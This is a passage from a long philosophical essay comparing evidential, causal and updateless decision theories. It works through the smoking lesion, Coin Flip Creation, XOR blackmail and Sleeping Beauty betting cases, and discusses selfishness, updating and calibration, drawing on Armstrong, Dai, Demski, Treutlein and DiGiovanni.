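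The agreement found in the last section, where UDT and EDT both one-box or both refrain, depends on the agent being a procedure-egoist. This is a slight problem for anyone who hopes to reconcile the theories, because ordinary self-interest looks more like body-egoism. A woman worried about cancer is worried about her own lungs, and she would presumably still be worried if she learned that the lesion had changed how she made decisions. On the other hand, under UDT, the agent starts by thinking of herself as an algorithm, so it is quite natural for her to care about whatever happens to the people who run it.

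### Selfish bets before the agent knows who she is

Armstrong found the same ambiguity in a betting problem that involves no prediction or lesion. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person, who is equally likely to be "Sleeping Beauty" or "Snow White". On tails, it creates both, in separate identical rooms. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The people are identical apart from their labels, so they all decide alike. The question is how much they should be willing to pay.

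Armstrong distinguishes physical selfishness, which is based on the continuity of a body, from psychological selfishness, which is based on the continuity of a mind. The physically selfish Beauty cares nothing for a world in which only Snow White exists. The psychologically selfish Beauty does care about it, because the one person there has her mind. If the price is £x, the payoffs that Beauty counts are these:

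| | Heads, only Beauty (25%) | Heads, only Snow White (25%) | Tails, both (50%) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Altruist who adds up everyone's welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |

Physical selfishness is close to body-egoism, and psychological selfishness is close to procedure-egoism. The second match is imperfect because, on tails, both women run the same procedure but the psychologically selfish Beauty counts only one of them. That problem doesn't arise in the Coin Flip Creation, where at most one person per world runs the agent's procedure. Armstrong's machine puts one mind into different bodies, so the psychological egoist has a stake in more worlds than the physical egoist. In the Coin Flip Creation, the body-egoist has the wider stake when Omega puts different minds into one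 body.

An earlier version of Armstrong's paper gave selfish agents only the £1/2 answer, by treating them like altruists who care about average welfare. The forum user Beluga argued for £2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In Beluga's argument, each of the two rooms contains a gnome before the coin toss, and a gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears beside it. For a gnome that doesn't know which room it is in, there are four equally likely cases. A human appears in three of them, and two of those three are tails cases, so the gnome should advise its human to pay up to £2/3. Beluga could see no reason for a selfish human to ignore this advice. The argument works for a human who is indifferent to worlds without her, just as a gnome is indifferent when no human appears beside it. Armstrong's 2017 revision allows both answers, one for each kind of selfishness.

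A commenter who defended Beluga warned that an egoist who is indifferent to worlds without her still has to assign them some constant utility. The constant doesn't matter in the betting problem, because buying a coupon doesn't affect whether anyone exists. It can matter when the agent can influence the probability of her own existence, as a procedure-egoist facing Omega's boxes can under selection. With a fair coin the constant cancels out, because each policy is absent from half of the prior. But if heads has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the better choice depends on the constant. If worlds without her procedure are worth $0, one-boxing is worth $100 and two-boxing $999.90. If they are worth $1,000, one-boxing is worth $1,099.90 and two-boxing $1,000. Ordinary selfishness doesn't determine which value to use. EDT avoids the problem by leaving those worlds out of the calculation.

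Armstrong's anthropic decision theory needs no probabilities for which person the agent is. It uses "linkings", which are restrictions on the combinations of decisions that different agents can reach. An agent accepts a linking if it will come true when both parties believe it and the other party would accept it too. The agent then maximises expected utility using the prior probabilities. Identical agents who believe they will decide alike do decide alike. If they believed they would decide differently, they would reason identically from that belief and reach the same decision, making the belief false. Omega's rule imposes a linking that holds whether or not anyone believes it, in which the person on heads one-boxes and the person on tails two-boxes. Only one combination of decisions is possible, so an altruist has no better one to aim for.

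### Whether selfishness survives reflection

Dai has worried about a deeper problem, which is that an updateless agent may have no business being selfish at all. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, he describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

1. Its utility depends on its own perceptions, as with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
2. Its utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, and its designers write a detailed description of the agent into the utility function.
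3. It begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Dai says that agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and are not "reflectively consistent", meaning that they would want to change themselves if they could. In a reply to a reader, he gave the example of an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units for the other. Afterwards, a copy whose utility depends on its own perceptions will take the 1 unit for itself. The original would therefore want to turn itself into another kind of agent before being copied.

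The second design is stable, but Dai thinks it can't describe people, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter replied that a brain could use a pointer instead of a description, and value "the person this brain belongs to". Similarly, a computer can store the position of some data in a file without storing the data, and the stored position keeps working as long as it stays on the same machine. This is a good answer for someone who already has a brain, but it helps less with an agent choosing a policy by the prior, because what the pointer refers to may depend on the policy she is choosing.

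Dai also asks what a person should do if she discovers that her selfishness came from the third design. She could freeze her present values, or she could decide that letting observations narrow her concern was a mistake and restore her earlier values. If she restores the values she had before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Using UDT, she would then judge policies as an altruist, and under Omega's rule she would be indifferent between the boxes.

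She may not have to rewind that far. The people who face Omega's boxes on heads and on tails have seen the same things, so an agent of the third kind still cares about both when she chooses. A woman facing the smoking lesion will have stopped caring about her neighbours, because she has observed many things they haven't. But if the lesion produces no craving, the versions of her with and without the lesion have had the same experiences up to now, and she still cares about both. Her concerns are therefore close to those of a body-egoist. This doesn't favour procedure-egoism, the one kind of selfishness that makes UDT refrain. To be a procedure-egoist, she would have to stop caring about someone with exactly her experiences because that person was going to decide differently.

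In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai puts values that refer to "me" first in his list of open problems. He says UDT only "solves" this problem by assuming it away. UDT can still favour one person over everyone else, provided that the favouritism is there from the start and no observation alters it, but the theory doesn't determine which person to favour. Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents able to change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

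### Good news for everyone

With Omega's rule in force, the recommendations in the Coin Flip Creation problem are as follows:

| Whose payoffs the agent counts | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure-egoist | One-box | One-box |
| Body-egoist, one world | One-box | Indifferent |
| Altruist, one world | One-box | Indifferent |
| Altruist, many worlds | Indifferent | Indifferent |

EDT and UDT disagree most clearly when the agent is an altruist and only one world exists. That world contains only one person created by Omega, and an altruist wants that person to be rich. One-boxing is conclusive evidence of heads, which is good for that person, so altruistic EDT one-boxes as firmly as egoistic EDT does. Altruistic UDT still sums over both results of the coin flip and is indifferent.

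Updateless EDT agrees with EDT here because it conditions on the policy, and so gives all the weight to the world in which that policy occurs. Treutlein's guess that a suitable version of UDT would be equivalent to updateless EDT therefore has to be restricted to agents who don't care about the worlds their procedure doesn't reach. For other agents, the answer depends on whether the expected utility sum includes those worlds.

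EDT and UDT disagree in the same way in the smoking lesion problem once the number of carriers is no longer fixed. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of the 2,000 people has the lesion. Refraining is then evidence that the agent lacks the lesion, but it isn't evidence about anyone else. An altruistic EDT agent therefore expects fewer cancers in total if it refrains, and values refraining $783,000 more than smoking, whatever the value of α. An altruistic UDT agent expects 1,000 carriers under either policy, so it still has no reason to refrain.

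EDT's verdict for an altruist thus depends on whether her counterparts exist, and even a small doubt about many worlds is enough to decide it. If she gives probability q to the many-worlds version of Omega's coin, and values each version by its average payoff, one-boxing leads by (1 − q) × $999,000, which is still $9,990 at 99% confidence in many worlds. It seems strange that an altruist should need a view about quantum mechanics to choose between two boxes, and UDT doesn't require one. An evidential theorist can answer that it would be stranger to ignore whether the counterparts exist. If there is only one world and the coin landed heads, the counterpart on tails never existed, and it is hard to see what an altruist owes that counterpart.

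Lewis's complaint that EDT manages the news has more force against the altruist than against the procedure-egoist. The procedure-egoist can reply that she cares where her procedure appears, and that her policy determines this. The altruist doesn't care where her procedure appears, so if she one-boxes for the sake of whoever exists, her only reason is that one-boxing would be a sign that the coin had landed well.

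## What changes when the agent learns something before acting

EDT refrains in the smoking lesion problem because refraining would be good news about the lesion. A medical scan could give the agent that news before she chose. Suppose the scan never errs. On Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, a carrier's 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000 and a non-carrier's 99% chance is worth $990,000. An EDT agent who has seen her result therefore values her options as follows:

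| Scan result | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Non-carrier | $991,000 | $990,000 |

After seeing the scan, an EDT agent smokes whatever it shows, because smoking is then worth $1,000 more to her than refraining, just as it is to a CDT agent. She can foresee this, which gives her a reason to avoid the scan. If agreeing to the scan is no evidence about the lesion, she expects $501,000 from being scanned and then smoking, and $892,000 from staying ignorant and refraining, so she would pay up to $391,000 not to learn the result. A CDT agent would pay nothing, since she would smoke either way. Lewis's remark about the ostrich fits the EDT agent's avoidance of the scan better than it fits her original refusal to smoke.

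An updateless agent needs a policy that covers both scan results. On a clean slate, smoking after both results is worth $501,000, smoking after only one is worth $500,500, and smoking after neither is worth $500,000. She therefore smokes whatever the scan shows. EDT also smokes once the result is known, so the scan brings it into agreement with clean-slate UDT.

Learning something before acting can also make EDT and updateless EDT disagree. Suppose that everyone is scanned, that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have a policy of smoking whatever the result, and that everyone else has a policy of refraining whatever the result. Conditioning on the policy then gives the familiar $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for refraining. Updateless EDT therefore refrains, even after a positive scan, when the agent knows that she has the lesion and that smoking would do her no harm. Only a peculiar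 lesion would produce these statistics, because it would have to influence what people do even after they learn whether they have it. But with such a lesion, updateless EDT would give up $1,000 for good news that the agent already knows is false.

### When Omega reveals the coin

The Coin Flip Creation problem has that structure, since Omega's coin determines what the agent will do when she faces the boxes. Suppose Omega now tells her how the coin landed before she chooses, and that it created her either to one-box on hearing "heads" or to two-box on hearing "tails".

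Without an announcement, EDT takes only the opaque box. After either announcement it takes both, because once the agent knows what the opaque box contains, taking the other box as well adds $1,000. This assumes that Omega very occasionally errs. If Omega never erred, two-boxing after "heads" would have probability zero and EDT couldn't evaluate it.

An updateless agent has three policies worth comparing. She can always one-box, always two-box, or act as the coin dictates. While Omega's rule holds, each of the first two policies confines her to one world, as before, but somebody who follows the coin can exist in both. (Defying the coin would leave her in neither.) For a procedure-egoist, who counts only what her own procedure receives, the values depend on how she treats a world that doesn't contain her:

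| Policy | Worlds without her count as $0 | Worlds without her are left out of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $500 | $1,000 |
| Act as the coin dictates | $500,500 | $500,500 |

If absent worlds count as zero, following the coin beats always one-boxing by $500, because the agent gets everything the one-boxer gets, plus $1,000 in the 50% of cases where the coin lands tails. If absent worlds are left out, always one-boxing wins by almost $500,000. Leaving them out is selection evaluation, defined earlier, and it matches updateless EDT if people who follow the coin are equally common on heads and on tails.

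The second method involves a strange kind of egoism. The one-boxer and the coin-follower both get $1 million on heads. They differ only in that the coin-follower also exists on tails, where she gets $1,000, and this nearly halves her score. Similarly, a shop chain can raise its average profit per branch by closing its least profitable branches, even if every branch makes money. An agent who leaves worlds where she doesn't exist out of the average would rather not exist on tails than exist there with $1,000.

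We can make the assumption explicit by letting c be the value she assigns to a world without her. Always one-boxing is then worth $500,000 + c/2, and following the coin is worth $500,500 whatever c is. One-boxing wins if c is above $1,000, that is, if she prefers being absent to being present with $1,000. Leaving absent worlds out amounts to setting c at $1,000,000 for the one-boxer and $1,000 for the two-boxer, so each policy's absent world gets the same value as the world where the policy occurs. It is hard to see why an egoist should value her absence more because she is rich in another world. The method does suit someone who takes her existence for granted and only wonders which world she is in. That attitude is natural for someone already standing in front of the boxes, but less so for an agent choosing a policy by the prior.

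In the discussion under *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Nesov recommended following the coin. He wrote that an agent who has been told its "gene" should act in line with it, since this gives the agent access to both worlds. That agrees with the first column of values. He also made the stronger claim that the contents of the boxes then make no difference. But they would matter if absent worlds count as zero and the person on tails had to pay $5,000 instead of receiving $1,000, because following the coin would then be worth $497,500 and always one-boxing $500,000. Nesov seems to assume that controlling what happens in a world is valuable in itself, perhaps because whoever is there in the agent's place may decide badly.

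Clean-slate evaluation still favours always two-boxing, which comes out $500 ahead of following the coin. As with the scan, this evaluation agrees with EDT once the agent is informed. Under either version of selection, the updateless agent who hears "heads" takes one box and leaves $1,000 that she can see is available, as she would in the transparent Newcomb problem.

### A letter that is always true

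The scan and the announced coin both raise the old dispute over whether a policy is evidence about a hidden cause. A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) avoids that dispute. In the original version, an artificial agent with large stock holdings thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can read its source code tries to extract money from it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a household version, which they call XOR blackmail ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two").

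A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and, for simplicity, infallible finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things holds:

1. She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
2. She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

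The letter explains all this. She receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

An EDT agent takes the letter as given and conditions on her act. She pays because she then has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence can't help her, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, because she would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own desires. A CDT agent holds the probability of termites fixed, so she sees that paying can't lower it and refuses.

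An updateless agent compares the two policies before any letter arrives. Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1%:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990 on average. In a town of 100 such houses, one of them infested, the predictor would collect $1,000 from each of 99 owners if all the owners were payers. If they were all refusers, only the owner of the infested house would get a letter, and the termites would do the same damage.

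Updateless EDT reaches this result by ordinary conditioning. Termites don't influence anyone's policy, so the homeowner learns nothing about her house from finding out that she is a refuser, and the probability of termites is 1% in both rows. Intervening on the policy would give the same numbers. EDT and updateless EDT therefore disagree only because EDT updates on the letter, which rules out the two cells of the table in which no letter arrives.

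EDT and CDT do choose differently in this case when the agent updates, and for a long time Demski considered it the main effective argument for CDT. He dropped that view in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* because updateless EDT also refuses. He argued that if we want an updateless theory anyway, the case gives us no reason to choose a causal one. Treutlein likewise classed the case as an attack on EDT's "lack of updatelessness", separate from the medical Newcomb problems.

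In a second case from Yudkowsky and Soares, updating makes CDT pay as well, which supports this diagnosis. In "mechanical blackmail", a program will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost both the victim and the blackmailer $1,000,000, and the blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, EDT and CDT agents both pay to avoid the larger loss. Updateless agents refuse, because the blackmailer never starts the program against a victim whose policy is to refuse.

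| | EDT | CDT | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The refusals in the first row have different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking a refuser who has termites what would have happened if she had paid. A CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. A functional decision theory agent answers that the letter would never have come.

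An agent who updates might still refuse if she suspects that she isn't the real homeowner. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that a predictor who simulates the agent leaves her unsure whether she is in the simulation, and that this makes her reasoning "more updateless". Whether she then refuses depends on how she uses the fact that she is reading the letter. Suppose the predictor simulates each of the 100 owners reading the letter once. If they all pay, there are 199 letter-readers, 100 simulated and 99 real, and only one of them belongs to the infested house. If they all refuse, there are 101 readers, and two of them belong to it. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of these readers, she puts her chance of termites at 0.5% if she pays and 2.0% if she refuses. The difference is worth about $15,000, so she still pays. If she uses the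 letter only to rule out worlds in which nobody reads it, she rules out nothing. Her chance of termites then stays at 1% whatever she does, so she refuses.

### The case for updating

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) accepts paying the predictor, which most of the writers discussed so far treat as a mistake. Once the letter has come from a perfect predictor, he says, it is logically impossible to refuse to pay and then find that there are no termites. If the agent foresees such letters, she can commit in advance to refusing, and EDT recommends doing so. With a 1% chance of termites, she would pay up to $990 to make that commitment.

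DiGiovanni's general argument depends on which options the agent has. She can bind herself to a policy if she gets the chance early enough. If she has already seen the evidence and nothing binds her, he sees no motivation for choosing as though she hadn't seen it, because a world in which the coin fell the other way doesn't exist, even if her prior gave it equal weight.

The main objection he considers is that agents who reason like this will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. He takes his example from Briggs. Scientists put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell one waking from another. In round figures, the bets are these:

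| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet offered at each waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, she may reason that tails produces twice as many wakings and put its probability at two-thirds. She also knows that she will make the same choice at both wakings, so under EDT she counts a gain of $12 for tails. The second bet then seems worth about $1.67, so she takes it too. Together, the two bets lose her $2 however the coin landed.

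DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then on this view she has reason to think tails more likely when she wakes, and losing money on the two bets combined doesn't show that her choice at that point is wrong. An EDT agent who chooses a commitment before observing anything does the same calculation as updateless EDT, so the two theories differ only when the agent gets the evidence before having a chance to commit.

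He also argues that refusing to update one's beliefs doesn't guarantee good results. In one of his cases, God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of ten people at random if it lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Suppose everyone in a red jacket may accept a bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish agent who finds herself in a jacket, and doesn't treat it as evidence, values the bet at $2. Before the jackets were handed out, a policy of accepting was worth 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to her. An agent who updates puts the probability of heads at 1 in 11 and correctly declines. The objection is fair against an agent who keeps her prior beliefs and then chooses act by act, but it doesn't apply to updateless EDT, which values the whole policy at −$0.25 and also declines.

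Dai also argued that an agent who expects to learn things later will often want its future self to stop updating, and will modify itself to ensure this if it can. Most of the agents that ever exist may therefore descend from ones that did this. Dai found it strange that updating should be correct when almost no agents would be doing it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents refrain from updating because their predecessors bound them, and that no predecessor bound him.

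Dai then asked what would stop him from acting as though one had. Someone who becomes updateless as an adult could adopt the prior he holds that day, or the one he held at fifteen, reasoning that his younger self would have made the commitment if he had known about it. DiGiovanni replied that this would correct a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical predecessor, which isn't his. His answer is consistent, but Dai's question also raises a difficulty for updateless decision theory. An updateless agent needs a prior to act from, and if she can choose how far back to go for it, the theory doesn't yet determine what she should do.

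In a later essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni objects to how people argue about these cases. In his view, a strong feeling that one should smoke, or shouldn't pay, can help us find a reason to act that way, but it isn't itself a reason, and the reason we find has to be convincing on its own. He cites Demski's robots and Treutlein's coin as examples of writers who start from the verdict. He shares the intuition that one should smoke, and traces it to the thought that deciding isn't about managing the news. But he also feels sure that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself in a prisoner's dilemma, and his reason for that looks like managing the news. If he can't explain the second intuition any other way, he may have to give up the first.

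In the essay, DiGiovanni also doubts arguments that criticize a pattern of choices across several situations without showing what is wrong with any one choice. The argument from Beauty's bets is of this type, as is the complaint that EDT agents keep losing money to honest blackmailers. But updateless theorists can accept his method and still disagree with him. "Choose what is best by the prior" is a general principle about how to weigh outcomes, so it can be the kind of reason he asks for. He concedes in the 2024 essay that he can't call someone wrong for treating it as a fundamental principle.

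He can say that the principle requires an agent to care about worlds she knows aren't real. Once the homeowner has received the letter, she knows which two cells of the table remain, and neither contains the $1,000 that a policy of refusing saves. If she refuses, she does so for the sake of a world where her house has no termites and no letter came.

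## Whether the problem can be posed to an agent that follows the theory

The agent could rely on the scan and on the blackmail letter, but it is less clear that she can rely on the statistics in the smoking lesion problem itself. Suppose all 2,000 people follow the same decision theory, nobody feels a craving, and everyone has heard the same facts. A deterministic procedure returns the same act for the same inputs, so carriers and non-carriers all do the same thing, and it is false that 90% of carriers smoke and only 10% of non-carriers do.

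| What everyone follows | Carriers who smoke (of 1,000) | Non-carriers who smoke (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture assumed in the problem | 900 | 100 |
| CDT | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| UDT, on a clean slate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| EDT, believing the stated figures | 0 | 0 |
| Updateless EDT, believing the same figures about policies | 0 | 0 |

A procedure that chose at random wouldn't help, since carriers and non-carriers would then smoke equally often.

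Demski raised this objection on EDT's behalf in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, where he called the original problem "ill-posed". He later applied it to CDT. A CDT agent who knows that she follows CDT must either disbelieve the statistics, because she expects other people to smoke as she does, or deny that the statistics apply to her. In *tobytrem's Shortform*, tobytrem asked for an argument against smoking, and another forum user replied that the problem isn't a legitimate test of either theory. To run the test, one would have to misinform the decision procedure about the statistics or damage the procedure by putting a lesion in it.

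The false figures worsen EDT's results more than those of CDT or clean-slate UDT. CDT and clean-slate UDT use only the overall probability of cancer, which is 50% in every row of the table, while EDT relies on the difference in cancer rates between smokers and refrainers. If everyone follows EDT and believes the stated figures, the 2,000 people average $500,000 each, when they could have averaged $501,000. The shortfall results from the false figures they were given, although it looks like a mistake by EDT.

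One critic of EDT has argued that this defence proves too much. Suppose everyone known to have got drunk and fallen off a cliff had never heard of EDT. An EDT agent still could not reasonably conclude that drinking near cliffs is safe for her. She therefore needs a reason to set aside the statistics about smokers but not those about drinkers.

### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski has since proposed a definition that supplies such a reason. He calls a state of belief and a set of available acts a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. He defines a decision problem as a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, though many philosophers would use the term for the decision-point itself. The function can query the procedure at several decision-points but can't read the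 procedure's code.

With this definition we can put a procedure f into a problem and calculate what happens. Each query comes with an observation O. The problem is "observation-calibrated" for f if the beliefs supplied with each query match the worlds that result, so that for every proposition X

Believed probability of X = P(X | O), given that f is the procedure in the problem

The condition doesn't apply when O has probability zero.

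That exception matters in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that she would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. She sees that the large box is full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since she can already see the money, while UDT recommends leaving the small one.

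The transparent Newcomb problem also describes a situation that some decision procedures can't get into, because an agent that would take both boxes never sees the large one full. Demski nevertheless considers it sound and the smoking lesion problem defective. When Omega considers how a two-boxer would respond to a full box, that observation has probability zero, so calibration doesn't constrain what the agent believes on seeing it. The two-boxer then sees an empty large box, correctly believes that it is empty, and leaves with $1,000. Any decision procedure can be run through these steps. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent observes only a description of the case. It is certain to receive this description, and part of the description is false if the agent follows CDT.

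One of Demski's readers had the opposite intuition. The lesion and smoking are only loosely correlated, which seems to leave the agent some freedom, whereas a perfect Omega makes it impossible to take both boxes after seeing them full. But Omega can be imperfect too. If it is right 99% of the time, an agent who would take both boxes sees a full large box 1% of the time and averages $11,000. An agent who would leave the small box behind averages $990,010, assuming she takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty. Both agents can have accurate beliefs throughout. Allowing a loose correlation doesn't make it possible to pose the smoking lesion problem, because if all the agents follow a single procedure, smoking isn't correlated with the lesion.

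Demski also considers a stricter condition, on which beliefs must be accurate even in queries about situations that Omega only imagines. Omega could then ask only about an agent who thinks she *seems* to see a full box and knows that she may be imaginary. This condition suits theories that update. He leans towards the looser one because it appears to allow more problems, and under it UDT's policies have the highest average utility. (UDT has to bring its own prior, which the problem doesn't supply, and he counts this as a real cost.)

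### What a slip would show

Calibration brings back EDT's trouble with acts of probability zero, since a calibrated procedure that never smokes must assign smoking a probability of zero. Demski considers three remedies. EDT could refuse ever to choose an act with probability zero, but then whoever sets the problem could force any act on the agent by ruling out the others. The calibration condition could apply only to what follows from each act, and not to the probabilities of the acts themselves. Or the agent could have a "trembling hand", so that she performs every act with at least a tiny probability.

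We can work out the accurate figures if we assume a trembling hand, meaning that people sometimes do the opposite of what they intend. Suppose that everyone means to refrain but one person in a hundred smokes by mistake. If carriers and non-carriers slip equally often, half of the smokers are carriers. EDT then values smoking at $501,000 and refraining at about $500,000, so it recommends smoking. The comparison stays the same once everyone means to smoke and a few refrain by mistake. Calibrated EDT therefore agrees with CDT and clean-slate UDT.

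If carriers smoke by mistake nine times as often as non-carriers, however, 90% of the people who do so are carriers, no matter how rare mistakes are. Smoking is then worth $109,000 and refraining is still worth about $500,000, so EDT refrains, and its beliefs are accurate. This is a smaller-scale version of the case in which the lesion forces some carriers to smoke. As before, EDT can be defended by having it condition on the decision instead of the act.

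With a trembling hand, the old statistics about drinking would still hold among EDT agents, unlike those about smoking. The few agents who got drunk by mistake near a cliff would fall off more often than the sober ones.

A causal theorist may object that EDT gets its answer here with the help of causal reasoning. Clean-slate evaluation intervenes on the agent's code by putting the same procedure into every body, with or without the lesion. The agent herself needs no causal knowledge, but whoever works out her calibrated beliefs does. The objection is correct, although an agent who could observe enough slips by people like her might reach the same beliefs without knowing what caused what.

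Demski thinks we can't criticise a theory for doing badly on a problem that is miscalibrated for it, and that we should compare two procedures only on problems that are calibrated for both. He usually counts miscalibration in a procedure's favour, because it means that the agent can't end up in the situation. He had earlier illustrated the idea with an Omega who cooks only meals that it predicts the agent will eat. An agent who dislikes pudding should be disposed to refuse it even if Omega has just served it, because Omega will never serve it to an agent with that disposition. He doesn't always count miscalibration in a procedure's favour, because a procedure can also keep its followers out of situations they would like.

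### Lewis's partly rational agent

David Lewis had already rejected this kind of restriction in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He granted that the tickle defence shows a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to agents who are only partly rational, and that we can ask whether their ways of deciding serve them well.

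The tickle defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), the agent must be sufficiently aware of her beliefs, her desires and her own deliberation, perhaps from observing herself deliberate. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the defence works if we understand rational deliberation properly, though he calls his proposal modest.

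Demski replies that Lewis treats decision theory as a source of advice, and that people who want advice may well be confused about themselves, but someone designing an agent has no reason to build that confusion in. Even an agent that can't introspect should learn from experience how it tends to behave, and Demski thinks this is enough for the tickle defence. He concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken and that learning doesn't always correct this. He would give up calibration only in exchange for more realistic guarantees about what an agent learns.

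But Lewis's agent need not be mistaken. Suppose the 2,000 people follow a mixture of theories, and the original figures hold for them. A woman who doesn't know which theory she follows can regard herself as a random member of this population, and her beliefs are accurate given how little she knows. Her beliefs fail Demski's test only because it compares them with what happens to people who run her procedure. The test therefore assumes the self-knowledge that Lewis wanted to do without. Most people wondering whether to smoke are probably more like this woman than like Demski's agent. If she settles on EDT, though, she has learned something about herself and should ask how common the lesion is among people who settle on EDT.

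### The test applied to Omega's coin

Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem can be posed to an agent that follows the theory, but only if the agent has unusual beliefs. A procedure that one-boxes occurs only after heads, so its calibrated credence in heads is 1, while the calibrated credence for a procedure that two-boxes is 0. A credence of one half is appropriate only for someone who doesn't yet know what her procedure will return.

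Omega can put Bob, who always one-boxes, into this problem, but only after the coin lands heads. A commenter on *Did EDT get it right all along?* complained that Omega can't put him into it at all, and was wary of problems that aren't compatible with every decision algorithm. But the restriction is no worse than the one in transparent Newcomb, where a perfect Omega can't show a two-boxer a full box. Demski also doesn't think a problem has to be calibrated for every procedure.

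Certainty about the coin is awkward for EDT, because a one-boxer who is sure of heads should want the other $1,000 too. EDT's recommendation again depends on what taking both boxes by mistake would be evidence of. If she could make that mistake after heads, she would get $1,001,000. EDT would then recommend two-boxing, and Omega would create EDT's followers only after tails. If Omega's rule covers mistakes as well, anyone who takes both boxes was created after tails, and one-boxing is better by $999,000. Treutlein's description fits the second reading better, since his Omega predicts perfectly what its creatures will do.

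On that reading, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Whether this counts in favour of one-boxing depends on how we score a procedure when Omega creates somebody else in its place. In Demski's definition, the problem returns a utility, but the definition doesn't specify whose. One-boxing scores higher if we evaluate as a procedure-egoist, but ties with two-boxing if we evaluate as a body-egoist.

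The story of the three gurus was meant to show that the winnings don't count. Treutlein replied that the lesson would never convince a tails child. He added, half-jokingly, that he was trying to convince his own readers, and that a reader who held out might be living in a tails world. A commenter on *Alien Implant* made much the same point about a box that writes people's choices according to the setting of a dial. If somebody persuaded everyone, it would mean that everyone's dial had been set that way.

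This is consistent, but it limits what a teacher can expect to achieve. The gurus can persuade all six children to one-box only if Omega's fair coin landed heads six times, which has a probability of 1 in 64. In a large population, about half will two-box whatever anyone teaches them. Similarly, if the figures in the smoking lesion problem hold, 1,000 of the 2,000 people will smoke however good the case for refraining.

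Treutlein thought that the guru objection would work equally well against Newcomb's original problem. Omega might have made its prediction ten years ago, and the agent might have studied with a guru since. She would still feel free to choose, and Omega would have foreseen the guru. The objector answered that she should take one box if Omega predicted today's choice, taking the guru's lessons into account, but both boxes if Omega only determined what her younger self would have done in an ordinary Newcomb problem, because then her present decision has no bearing on the prediction. A lesion that shaped someone's thinking long before she heard of EDT seems closer to the second case.

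The forum user Heighn goes further in *No, EDT did not get it right all along* (2022), denying that Omega's coin poses a proper decision problem. Heighn thinks it makes sense to ask which procedure one would want to run in Newcomb's problem, because Omega may have simulated it, but not in the Coin Flip Creation problem, because the coin determines the procedure. If the coin lands heads, no agent follows functional decision theory, and if it lands tails, the agent follows the theory and rightly takes both boxes. Heighn makes the same objection to the version with a simulation.

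One commenter agreed, because we normally imagine an agent that asks for advice and takes it, whereas Omega has built its creatures to ignore our advice. The commenter hesitated to call them agents. Someone replied that they could be agents if Omega had given them a decision theory that leads to the required act, since programmers do the same with any artificial agent.

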